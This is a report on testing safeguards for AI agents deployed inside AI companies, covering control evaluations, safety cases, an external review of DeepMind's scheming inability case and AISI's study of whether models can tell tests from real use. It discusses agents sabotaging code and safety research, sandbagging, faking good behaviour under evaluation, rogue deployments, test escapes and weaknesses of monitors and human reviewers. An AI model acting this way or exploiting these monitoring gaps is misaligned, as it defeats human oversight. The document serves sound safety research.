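# Testing safeguards on AI agents before internal deployment: a five-stage process from specification to extrapolation

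## Why safeguards are tested before an AI agent is used inside a company

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files and using other software. The companies that train the most capable models now rely on agents for much of their own work, including writing code, running experiments and checking other models. They use safeguards, which are measures outside the model that limit the harm it can do, such as restricted permissions, monitoring or human review. An agent's control protocol is the full set of safeguards and rules under which it runs. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards hold, on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them.

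Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work, though only for its maker. Internal deployment usually precedes public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some models may never be released. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July 2026 was an internal model, "Model 2". The company has no plans to release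 it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What an internal agent can reach

A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, but Kwon and Casper point out that an internal research agent may be able to read the company's private code, write to its experimental code, launch training runs and call other AI systems. Companies also relax the restrictions they train into public models, and their researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models often have access to security controls, to the systems that run safety tests, and to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights out of the company can run the model without the company's safeguards.

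An agent that helps to build the next model could also do damage that outlasts the agent itself, by poisoning the new model's training data or corrupting the automated graders that score it during training. Delaney and colleagues warn that such acts could compound over time and be hard to detect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that covertly pursues its own goals could gather resources through its role in AI research, while its developers believed they were merely automating their work. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar threat, in which a model with powerful access tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

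For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without human knowledge or approval. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The report falls short of an audit because the companies could redact private details and could withdraw without public notice before publication. Even so, its findings suggest that the problem is not limited to later models.

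Few outsiders can check any of this. Users report problems with a public product, and researchers and journalists examine it, but an internal one gets no such scrutiny. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. However, Delaney and colleagues observe that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. The quality of the evidence therefore depends largely on what the developer chooses to produce.

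### Two ways to argue that a deployment is safe

A developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds. The reader presumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, so a list of good practices that the developer followed is not enough. Critics of safety cases in other industries say they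 give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

The simplest argument that a model won't cause a particular harm is that it lacks the capability to do so. This is called an inability argument, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes how to make one. Specialists list the ways the model could cause the harm if nothing restrained it. They then design test tasks that a model would have to be able to do to cause the harm in any of these ways, and they train the model on those tasks to draw out its best performance. If it still fails, and the specialists have been about as inventive as a real attacker would be, the developer can claim that the model is harmless in this respect wherever it runs, even on an unmonitored server.

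The training step matters because a model can score poorly when testers have done too little elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) or when the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on the test). A larger problem is that inability arguments weaken as models improve, and Delaney and colleagues judge them the most likely of all safety arguments to do so. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of cognitive work would have at least some of the dangerous capabilities that developers test for. An agent that can do a software engineer's job already has many of the skills it would need to sabotage that work.

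In a safeguard argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, the developer concedes that a model has a dangerous capability but claims that the safeguards around the model would stop it from using that capability. For example, a model might be able to develop a weapon with unrestricted internet access, but not while a monitoring system watches what it does. This claim is weaker than a claim that the model lacks the capability, because it holds only for a particular set of permissions and monitors. If the developer widens the permissions, it has to make a new argument. The claim also depends on the weights staying secure, because someone who stole them would run the model without the monitor.

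Developers can also argue that a model is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause harm but reliably would not. Clymer and colleagues think that making this argument conservatively for advanced systems will require fundamental research advances, and Delaney and colleagues note that models sometimes fake good behaviour under evaluation. Safeguard arguments are attractive in the meantime because they do not depend on knowing the model's goals.

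### Why the test assumes a hostile model

Suppose an agent works behind a monitor for a year and nothing goes wrong. Perhaps the monitor is excellent. Perhaps the agent never tried anything, and the monitor would have missed it if it had. A year of good behaviour fits both stories, so it is poor evidence about the monitor. A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. On any one occasion,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail, given an attempt).

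The first factor is the model's propensity, meaning how often it tries to do something rather than whether it can. Nobody knows how to measure this well for rare and serious misbehaviour. A control evaluation avoids this problem by setting propensity to one. Testers have a model attack on every run and count how often it succeeds. If 2 attempts in 100 succeed, the measured risk is 2% per occasion, and a real agent that seldom attacks would pose less. This is a conservative estimate, designed so that its errors overstate the risk. A developer can assume hostility for the test even if it believes its model is well disposed.

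The estimate is conservative only if the attacks in the test are at least as good, and at least as well timed, as those the real agent could mount. The red team, the people or models assigned to make the safeguards fail, must produce these attacks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, accepts a red team's failure as evidence only if there are also positive reasons to think the team is capable and well motivated. Clymer and colleagues think the red team has some advantages because it knows the countermeasures, can refine an attack over many tries and can use AI help. They doubt that these advantages last against systems with superhuman output. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a safety-case framework for models that manipulate people, places this difficulty earlier, when systems become comparable to human experts. According to both works, developers will probably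 need trustworthiness arguments eventually, so safeguard testing is a method for a limited range of capability.

Korbak and colleagues applied this approach in January 2025. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a worked sketch of a control safety case for language-model agents, highlighting key claims and evidence such as control evaluations.

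### Why the real deployment is no place for the test

The most faithful test would be to run a hostile agent on the company's actual systems, but if the safeguards failed, the agent would do real damage. Incidents in the summer of 2026 gave some idea of how serious that damage could be. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models in their own cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) collects these cases and quotes OpenAI as saying that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". These tests were supposed to be isolated, and a test deliberately run on live systems would accept the same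 danger from the start.

A company that watches its agents at their ordinary work instead of testing its safeguards can miss rare harmful behavior. If an agent attempts something harmful once in a million actions, an observer who follows 10,000 actions has about a 99% chance of seeing no attempt, but the company should expect around ten attempts over ten million actions. Clymer and colleagues make a similar point about rare failures in general. A deployment usually contains far more inputs than an evaluation, so a failure can be too rare to show up in testing and still common enough to occur in use. Such a failure may be the catastrophe that the safety case was supposed to rule out.

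Failures are also hard to count in a live system, because the count includes only those that somebody noticed, and successful concealment lowers it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's incidents initially went undetected. In the OpenAI case, outside investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and early terminations. In an artificial test, the testers give the model its harmful goal, so they know which runs contain an attack and can compare that list with what the safeguards caught.

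The drawback of testing before deployment is that the test runs on a reproduction of the company's internal systems. These systems change continually, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it may be hard to verify that the reproduction matches them.

### The five stages of a test

In the specification stage, the developer starts from the work it wants the agent to do, the permissions the agent would hold and the harms in question. It turns these into a claim that a test could refute, which is that the agent, under a particular control protocol, has at most a stated probability of causing a particular harm over a stated period. The developer also writes a fixed description of the safeguards, lists the changes that would require a new safety case, and sets rules for the red team, such as whether it may refine its attacks over repeated tries.

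The developer then builds a test environment (also called a "proxy environment"), an artificial setting that stands in for the real deployment. The developer bases it on the description of the deployment and knowledge of the work done there. The resulting tasks give the agent legitimate work and an opportunity to do harm, and the developer has a way to check afterwards whether the agent did harm.

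Testing safeguards requires a model to act as the attacker, and the deployed model may do this poorly. It may refuse, deliberately underperform (sandbag), or behave differently because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested or its tendency to say so. Testers therefore often use a stand-in, called a model substitute. They start with measurements of the deployed model's capabilities and a set of candidates, including models deliberately trained to pursue sabotage. After eliciting the chosen model's capabilities, they should have an attacker at least as capable as the deployed model, and evidence that it is.

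The test combines the control protocol, the environment and the stand-in model. The red team directs the attacks while the safeguards operate as they would in real use, and the testers score each run. They then calculate the share of attacks that caused harm, the share that the safeguards stopped and the number of false alarms on honest work. They use these results to make a conservative estimate of the risk.

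Extrapolation extends that estimate from perhaps a few hundred runs to a deployment of many agents over many months. It requires the test results, the size and length of the deployment, and a judgement of transfer, which is how well test results hold in the real deployment. It produces a verdict on the original claim, along with its known defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step in the safety case if they proved true. For example, the real agent might be able to reach a system that the test environment left out.

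## Specifying the claim, the deployment and the safeguards

A red team's success rate of 2 attacks in 100 means little until the company knows what counted as a harmful action, what the agent could access, how many chances a real agent would have to take such an action, and whether the same safeguards will still be running next month. Testers need to settle these matters before the first run, because afterwards they can choose definitions that make the result look better.

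A specification defines the outcome the company will not accept, the highest probability of that outcome it will tolerate, and the period that probability covers. It also defines the agent's users, tools and permissions, the exact version of the safeguards, and the threat model (who or what could cause the harm, and by what route). In 2026, outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case that did not specify several of these. The safety case argued mainly that the model was incapable of causing the harm, but it also relied on human oversight, and most of the reviewers' questions about its scope apply equally to a control evaluation.

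### DeepMind's safety case and its external review

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, and applied it to the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Two abilities matter to the argument. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant details of one's own deployment and use them. The argument has two branches:

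- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

If both statements are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues supported the first with earlier literature and an analogy to employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They supported the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials on eight of the eleven situational-awareness tests and low success rates on three of the five stealth tests.

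Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. The team then listed defeaters, drew up its own model of the system, traced possible routes to harm and wrote three counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they recommend to counter the confirmation bias of a safety case's own writers. DeepMind had little involvement. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. It does not appear to have published a reply.

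The reviewers thought the top-level claim was clear and the tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for releasing the tests openly. They found the justification more explicit about its structure and its own possible defeaters than most public justifications for deploying a model. Many of the defeaters they listed came from DeepMind's paper. They described the gaps they found as the current state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind.

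The reviewers could not establish whether the safety case was meant to support the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. There is some evidence that it was exploratory. In the September 2025 version of its rules on dangerous capabilities, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to them. Two months later, however, the company used the argument in a risk assessment. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) acknowledged that outside testers had found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. An argument used to judge a model's risk needs a specification,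 whatever its original purpose.

### The outcome, the threshold and the period

Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm". In a separate 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that society has not set one, so the developer must say what scale of harm its safety case covers. They based their own working definition on New York's RAISE Act and British security guidance, and it covers any single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

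Testers have to score every run of a control evaluation, but a billion-dollar loss can't occur in a test environment. They therefore need a concrete event they can check for, such as a harmful code change going live, and an argument that links this event to the loss the company fears. Without an agreed event, two people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the safeguards failed, and the measured success rate then depends on who did the scoring.

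The wording of the claim also matters. The reviewers noticed that the claim in the diagram of DeepMind's argument was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, while the claim in the text was limited to severe harm through scheming. They took the broader wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. But read literally, the broader wording covers routes to harm that none of the tests examined.

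The abstract of DeepMind's paper called the models "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm, but the reviewers found no quantitative target anywhere in the safety case. They point out that without one, it is impossible to determine how good the evidence needs to be. The number of test runs needed also depends on the target. A few hundred might be enough if the tolerated risk is one in ten per attack, but would be far too few if it is one in a million. The reviewers cite failure probabilities of around one in a billion as typical for systems that can cause severe harm, and say that no known method can demonstrate such a low probability by observing behaviour alone.

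In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says it does not try to quantify the effect on downstream risk because its threat models for automated AI research are abstract and novel, with no historical data. That is a fair reason not to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers in a control evaluation, where the threshold can apply to a defined event and the red team's attacks supply data.

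Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest version of the company's rules, requires that risk fall to "an acceptable level", again without giving a figure. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in practice for chemical, biological and similar weapons. It also describes the new threshold for stealth and situational awareness as notably vague, and unclear about which tests would show that a model had reached it.

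A probability should also be stated with the time period it covers. A risk of one in a thousand per day comes to about 31% over a year. The reviewers cite a figure of one in a billion without saying whether it is per hour of operation or per year, and those would be very different risks.

DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the near future, including "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this limit to anything measurable. They also worried that planning, creativity and a grasp of what other people believe make a product more useful but contribute to stealth or deception. DeepMind was therefore working to build some of the abilities that its safety case required the models to lack. Six months after the safety case appeared, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven situational-awareness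 challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and that its scores were not consistently better than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company learned this by running the tests again, which is a sounder basis for extending a safety case than a fixed time limit. The reviewers want developers to name the changes that force a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment.

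Harm can also occur after the period ends. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reworked DeepMind's argument for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The timing problems they raise include growth in the model's capability while the claim is in force, and code already inside products the company has shipped. A bad change that goes live in the fifth month might injure someone in the ninth. The specification should state whether the period covers the agent's actions or the harm they cause, since testers can observe only the actions.

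### The users, tools and permissions

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used "AI model" to mean only the language model or also the software that turns it into an agent, including its memory and tools. They drew up their own breakdown of the system, with eleven components in four layers. The first layer is the people who assign tasks and approve results. The second assembles the agent's instructions and stores its memory, the third is the language model, and the fourth contains the access rules, tools, monitors, logs and procedures for handling incidents. The reviewers say DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, which is a little harsh because they also describe the situational-awareness tests as running the model as an agent on a Linux machine. But the tests did not reproduce DeepMind's own tools, memory and monitors.

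The difference matters because the surrounding system can supply what the model lacks. An agent doesn't need to work out how the company's network is arranged if an engineer has pasted the documentation into its instructions. An agent with memory can also pick up details over many sessions, which a single-session test will not reveal.

A larger question was whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Google Cloud. The reviewers considered the exposure substantial either way, but use across Google creates many more routes to harm. In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google DeepMind partly answered the question by defining an internal deployment as a release restricted to Google employees. It also defined a "high-risk" kind, for uses such as building internal security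 infrastructure or automating AI research. Once a model reaches certain capability levels, these uses need approval before they begin. The definitions do not specify which teams may use a given model, or with what permissions. The safety case for each deployment has to specify this, because a company-wide policy could hardly do so.

A vague specification weakens the later stages. The people who build the test environment will leave out systems they don't know the agent can reach, so the test will provide no evidence about those systems. Any extrapolation from the test also depends on how many opportunities for harm the agent gets, which is determined by the number of users and the kind of work they assign.

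Describing a deployment can lead a company to change it. In the RobotCorp exercise, Barrett and colleagues found that trying to justify their understanding of the system led them to revise both the system and the argument. If a company cannot specify what its agent has access to, it could cut the agent's permissions until it can.

### The exact version of the safeguards

One of the reviewers' first doubts was whether this was an inability argument or a control argument. DeepMind presented it as an inability argument. But how stealthy a model must be depends on how closely people watch it, so the first branch depends on the quality of the company's safeguards. DeepMind called these "default oversight" and did not describe who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down.

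The comparison with human employees is doubtful without those details. Agents work faster than people, produce more than their overseers can read, and run as many copies that may all fail in the same way. DeepMind itself had raised several of these points, including the possibility that economic pressure would lead a developer to adopt weaker oversight. The reviewers suggest limiting the claim to an environment with named oversight mechanisms and treating it as void wherever those mechanisms are missing.

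Testers also need a precise description of the safeguards. "An AI monitor with human review" could describe many different systems. The description has to include the monitoring model, its instructions, the score at which it raises an alert, the share of alerts that a person reads and how long that person has to respond. If the company later raises the alert score to reduce false alarms, the monitor will miss attacks that it caught in the test, and the old success rate will no longer apply.

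The reviewers likewise say that evidence about one version of a model gives no guarantee about the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats its tests. Developers do not always need to repeat the tests exactly. Google DeepMind, for example, ran its misalignment tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and used separate capability tests to conclude that the final version was not materially different. A company could do something similar for safeguards, as long as it decides in advance which differences count as material.

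An agent that writes code for the company may end up working on its own monitors. The reviewers warn that a hostile model could then attack the oversight itself. The company should therefore store the tested version where the agent cannot alter it, and check that the version in use matches. A full public description of the safeguards would help an attacker, so the reviewers accept that developers may withhold such details. They ask developers to state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outsiders where possible. The need for such descriptions is growing, as developers now present control measures as safeguards in their own right. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, lists AI control among the model's mitigations.

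### The threat model

Phuong and colleagues considered three threats, which were sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. The reviewers called this a useful starting point, but found no systematic record of causes and consequences and no argument that the list was complete. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) uses a longer list. It assesses at least eight pathways to catastrophic harm separately, including poor work on safety research, leaks that damage the company, and sabotage inside other AI developers. The length of the list matters because a red team attacks the routes on it, and a success rate of zero on those routes is not evidence that an untested route is safe.

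The reviewers also checked DeepMind's list by looking for past cases of severe harm that had required no great stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The reviewers argue that access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls were what mattered in both cases.

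These examples are evidence against the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Still, a hostile agent that can push a change straight to live systems may need to succeed only once, and being discovered an hour later may not matter to it. Whether the agent needs stealth depends on its permissions and on how fast the harm happens.

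Some of the routes the reviewers traced involve no hostile model. An employee might grant an agent too much access by mistake, or a team might trust its agents so much that nobody understands the code any more. A control evaluation does not measure these risks, so the specification should state that it excludes them, so that the company knows to cover them in some other way.

The threat model should state the assumption that the agent is hostile. One of the reviewers' early complaints was that DeepMind had looked at what the model could do and ignored its propensity to misbehave. DeepMind's claim did not depend on that propensity, but an estimate of it is still useful. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios.

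### How strongly the tests supported the claim

The reviewers also asked how much DeepMind's test results proved. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, they considered whether E would be more likely if C were true than if C were false. The ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

expresses this, and a value close to 1 means that the evidence hardly bears on the claim. They judged three matters separately: proxy validity (whether the tasks capture the ability in question), performance (whether the model really did badly on them) and transfer. They graded the support on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

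| Ability | Proxy validity | Performance | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Situational awareness | Weak | Moderate | Weak |

Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claims about how the model behaved on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claims about what it could do in deployment. In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, success depended on the model noticing that it could not finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. A model that understands its situation could also fail such a task because it is bad at using tools. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support.

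These grades are the judgement of two team members, who found the exercise valuable but its output not directly useful. They published no numerical ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The low grades for transfer are still plausible. The missing specification partly explains them, because it is hard to judge how closely a test resembles a deployment that nobody has described.

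### A running example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company wants a coding agent to work on its internal software for six months. Some of that software protects the company's most valuable models. Each change the agent proposes to that code is a high-stakes opportunity, meaning an occasion on which a hostile agent could cause the unacceptable outcome. The company expects 10,000 such changes.

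| Element | What the company fixes |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable outcome | A deliberately harmful change by the agent to security-critical code goes live |
| Risk threshold | At most a 1% chance that this happens even once in the whole period |
| Period | Six months or 10,000 high-stakes opportunities, whichever comes first; a change counts on the day it goes live |
| Users | 200 engineers on named teams |
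| Tools and permissions | The agent can read the company's code, run tests and propose changes; it cannot approve its own changes, use the internet or open model weights |
| Safeguards | One stored version of the control protocol: an AI monitor scores every proposed change, and a person must approve any change that scores above a fixed level |
| Threat model | The agent tries to slip in a harmful change during assigned work; honest mistakes and attacks by outsiders need separate arguments |
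| Changes that end the claim | A new model, wider permissions, or any alteration to the monitor, its instructions or the alert level |

The 1% threshold is a round number chosen for convenience. A real company would base its threshold on the damage a harmful change could do, and might well want a stricter one. Even 1% is demanding, since it allows an average risk of only about one in a million per opportunity.

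The figure of 10,000 opportunities is a forecast and could easily be wrong. If the engineers like the agent and give it three times as much work as planned, it will reach 10,000 in about two months. The company will then have to stop the agent's work on security-critical code or make a new safety case, even though neither the agent nor its safeguards have changed.

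## Building a test environment that stands in for the real deployment

The invented company in the running example now knows what it wants to test and needs a copy of the deployment for the tests. Its engineers take a snapshot of the security-critical code, replace the passwords and keys with dummies, and collect assignments like those the agent will get from its 200 users. They install the stored version of the monitor and find people to review the changes it flags.

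A test environment will differ from the real deployment, however carefully people build it. NASA's handbook for people who build simulations (2026) gives several reasons: knowledge of the real system is incomplete, nobody can include every variation, and unnecessary detail adds cost and distracts from the question. It also advises that what a model leaves out can matter as much as what it contains.

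In a control evaluation, each difference between the test environment and the real deployment can make the safeguards look better or worse than they are. The company may then approve a dangerous deployment or be more cautious than it needs to be.

### What the environment has to reproduce

The test needs realistic tasks because an agent attacking a codebase would hide the attack among ordinary work. If the tasks are short and tidy, a harmful change is easier to spot than it would be in a large, messy codebase, and the monitor looks better than it is. Tasks that make sabotage unusually easy make the safeguards look worse than they are, because sabotage would be harder in most real assignments.

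If the test agent lacks tools or permissions that the real agent has, the safeguards will look better than they are, because the red team can't try attacks that need that access. For example, if only the real agent can message engineers, the red team can't test whether it could persuade someone to approve a bad change. A simulated tool that returns garbled output may also make the safeguards look better, by causing an attack to fail that would have worked with the real tool. Giving the test agent permissions that the real agent lacks makes the safeguards look worse.

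Staff are harder to copy than software. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of honest changes and 90% of harmful ones. In a test with 100 honest changes and 100 attacks, the reviewers receive about 91 alerts, of which 90 are real. In the deployment, 10,000 honest changes would produce about 100 alerts, all of them false. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 false alarms will probably check the next alert less carefully than one who finds an attack behind almost every alert, so the test overstates how well human review works. The company can reduce this error by mixing the attacks into much more honest work. Hiring outsiders as reviewers for the test may cause a smaller error in the other direction, since the engineers who wrote the code might spot a strange change that a newcomer would miss.

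The company can copy the software safeguards exactly, because the specification names a stored version. But a monitor that responds immediately in the test may run hours behind in real use, when it has far more to read, and the test would then overstate its strength. Leaving out a layer of protection, such as the company's network restrictions, makes the safeguards look weaker, which is acceptable if the company wants a conservative estimate.

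### What the environment cannot reproduce

Some features of the deployment are missing from any safe and affordable test. Each omission can distort the result in either direction.

| Missing feature | Why the safeguards may look better than they are | Why they may look worse than they are |
|---|---|---|
| Real secrets | A stolen dummy key opens nothing, so the test doesn't show what the agent could do next | Testers may count the theft as harm even if the real key would have been useless to the agent |
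| Real harm | Damage can't spread to people and systems the testers didn't think of | Testers count a harmful change as soon as it goes live, though someone might have reversed it in time |
| Full scale | Reviewers handle few alerts, and large numbers of agents can't work together | The monitor sees too few actions to notice a pattern across many of them |
| Months of use | Staff don't grow careless, and the agent doesn't gradually learn about the company | The company has no time to notice a weakness and repair it |

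Nobody knows how large these errors are, so the company can't assume that they cancel out. It can choose errors that make the safeguards look worse, for example by counting every theft of a dummy key as harm or giving reviewers more alerts than they would normally get. It can't do this for everything in the table. For example, no scoring rule will reveal what an agent would learn about its colleagues in five months, and the company should list that gap as a defeater.

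### AISI's attempt to rebuild a real setting

A company also needs a way to check how closely its test environment matches the real deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published by AISI in April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues simulated a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working as a research assistant inside Anthropic. They were measuring propensity, meaning whether models would sabotage safety research of their own accord, rather than the strength of safeguards. But their test, like a control evaluation, needed a convincing setting, and they measured how convincing it was.

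Souly and colleagues started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the evaluator, simulates the environment of the model under test. The evaluator writes the users' messages and makes up the output of every command. With little guidance, it often invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results or played the user unconvincingly. The researchers therefore inspected the requests that the real Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers to work out which tools the agent has and how it manages its context. They then built a similar simulated agent, which left the evaluator with less to invent.

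They then collected three sets of transcripts:

- **Real sessions:** logs of AISI's own staff using Claude Code.
- **Re-run sessions:** a language model summarised each real session as a task, and the model under test did that task in the simulation.
- **Sabotage scenarios:** the model under test did sensitive safety research in the simulation, with opportunities to do it badly on purpose. In one kind of scenario, it had to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. Sometimes the model to be changed was the agent itself.

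The re-run sessions repeat the tasks from the real sessions in a different environment, so anything that reveals a session is a re-run should come from the environment. The sabotage scenarios use the same environment as the re-run sessions but different tasks.

In the pairwise comparison, Souly and colleagues showed a model two transcripts from different sets, in random order, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, distinguished real sessions from re-run ones 62% of the time. Most of the models did worse than chance, picking the real session as the evaluation more than half the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the rebuilt setting and the original Petri, it judged the rebuilt version less test-like 74% of the time.

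Souly and colleagues also loaded a single finished transcript into a model's context, as if the model had just done the work, and asked whether it had been in an evaluation. This is closer to the position of a deployed agent, which can judge only from its own situation. The models said yes at similar rates for real and re-run sessions.

In the pairwise comparison, however, every model judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions. In the later questioning, the models still called these scenarios evaluations at a high rate, only slightly lower than with the original Petri. To explain why, the models often cited the high stakes and the sensitive subject.

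The 62% figure has limits. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, whereas each judge saw simulated sessions it had produced itself, so the Opus model may have detected a difference in writing style rather than a flaw in the setting. Souly and colleagues did not run these comparisons on GPT-5, one of the four models in the study. AISI's staff may also use a coding agent differently from the staff of an AI company.

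### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

A model can suspect it is being tested because of flaws in the environment, such as implausible command output or a user who writes like a chatbot. Testers can fix these flaws, and the results for ordinary tasks suggest that AISI had mostly done so for the models of the time. The task itself can also raise suspicion. A request to help weaken another model's instinct for self-preservation is unusual no matter how realistic the environment is.

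Souly and colleagues think it may be unavoidable that some tasks hint to the agent that it is being tested, because many of the harms they test for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models. They argue that the test can still represent the deployed agent's behaviour if that agent gets the same tasks, because it will have the same suspicions. This argument depends on the mix of tasks being the same. An agent that receives one odd request after months of routine coding may react differently from one that receives it at the start of a session.

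AISI had no logs of real work on tasks as sensitive as its sabotage scenarios, so it compared the scenarios with logs of ordinary work. It is therefore unclear how much of the models' success came from the sensitive subject matter and how much from remaining flaws in the simulation, which may be worse in unusual scenarios. A company could reduce this uncertainty by logging honest work on its own security-critical code and comparing the scenarios with those logs.

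Souly and colleagues separately counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Across all scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Even passing or hypothetical mentions counted, and the models often went on to work as though the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its reasoning.

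A model that rarely mentions being tested may still be good at recognizing tests. The Opus model mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, yet it was slightly better at telling tests from real use in some of the direct comparisons. The evaluator could also rewind a conversation when the model voiced suspicion and try another approach. Partly for this reason, Souly and colleagues found fewer mentions in the final versions of the conversations. They acknowledge that the evaluator may sometimes have settled on a version in which it failed to notice the model's suspicion. Testers who allow rewinding should also report the discarded attempts.

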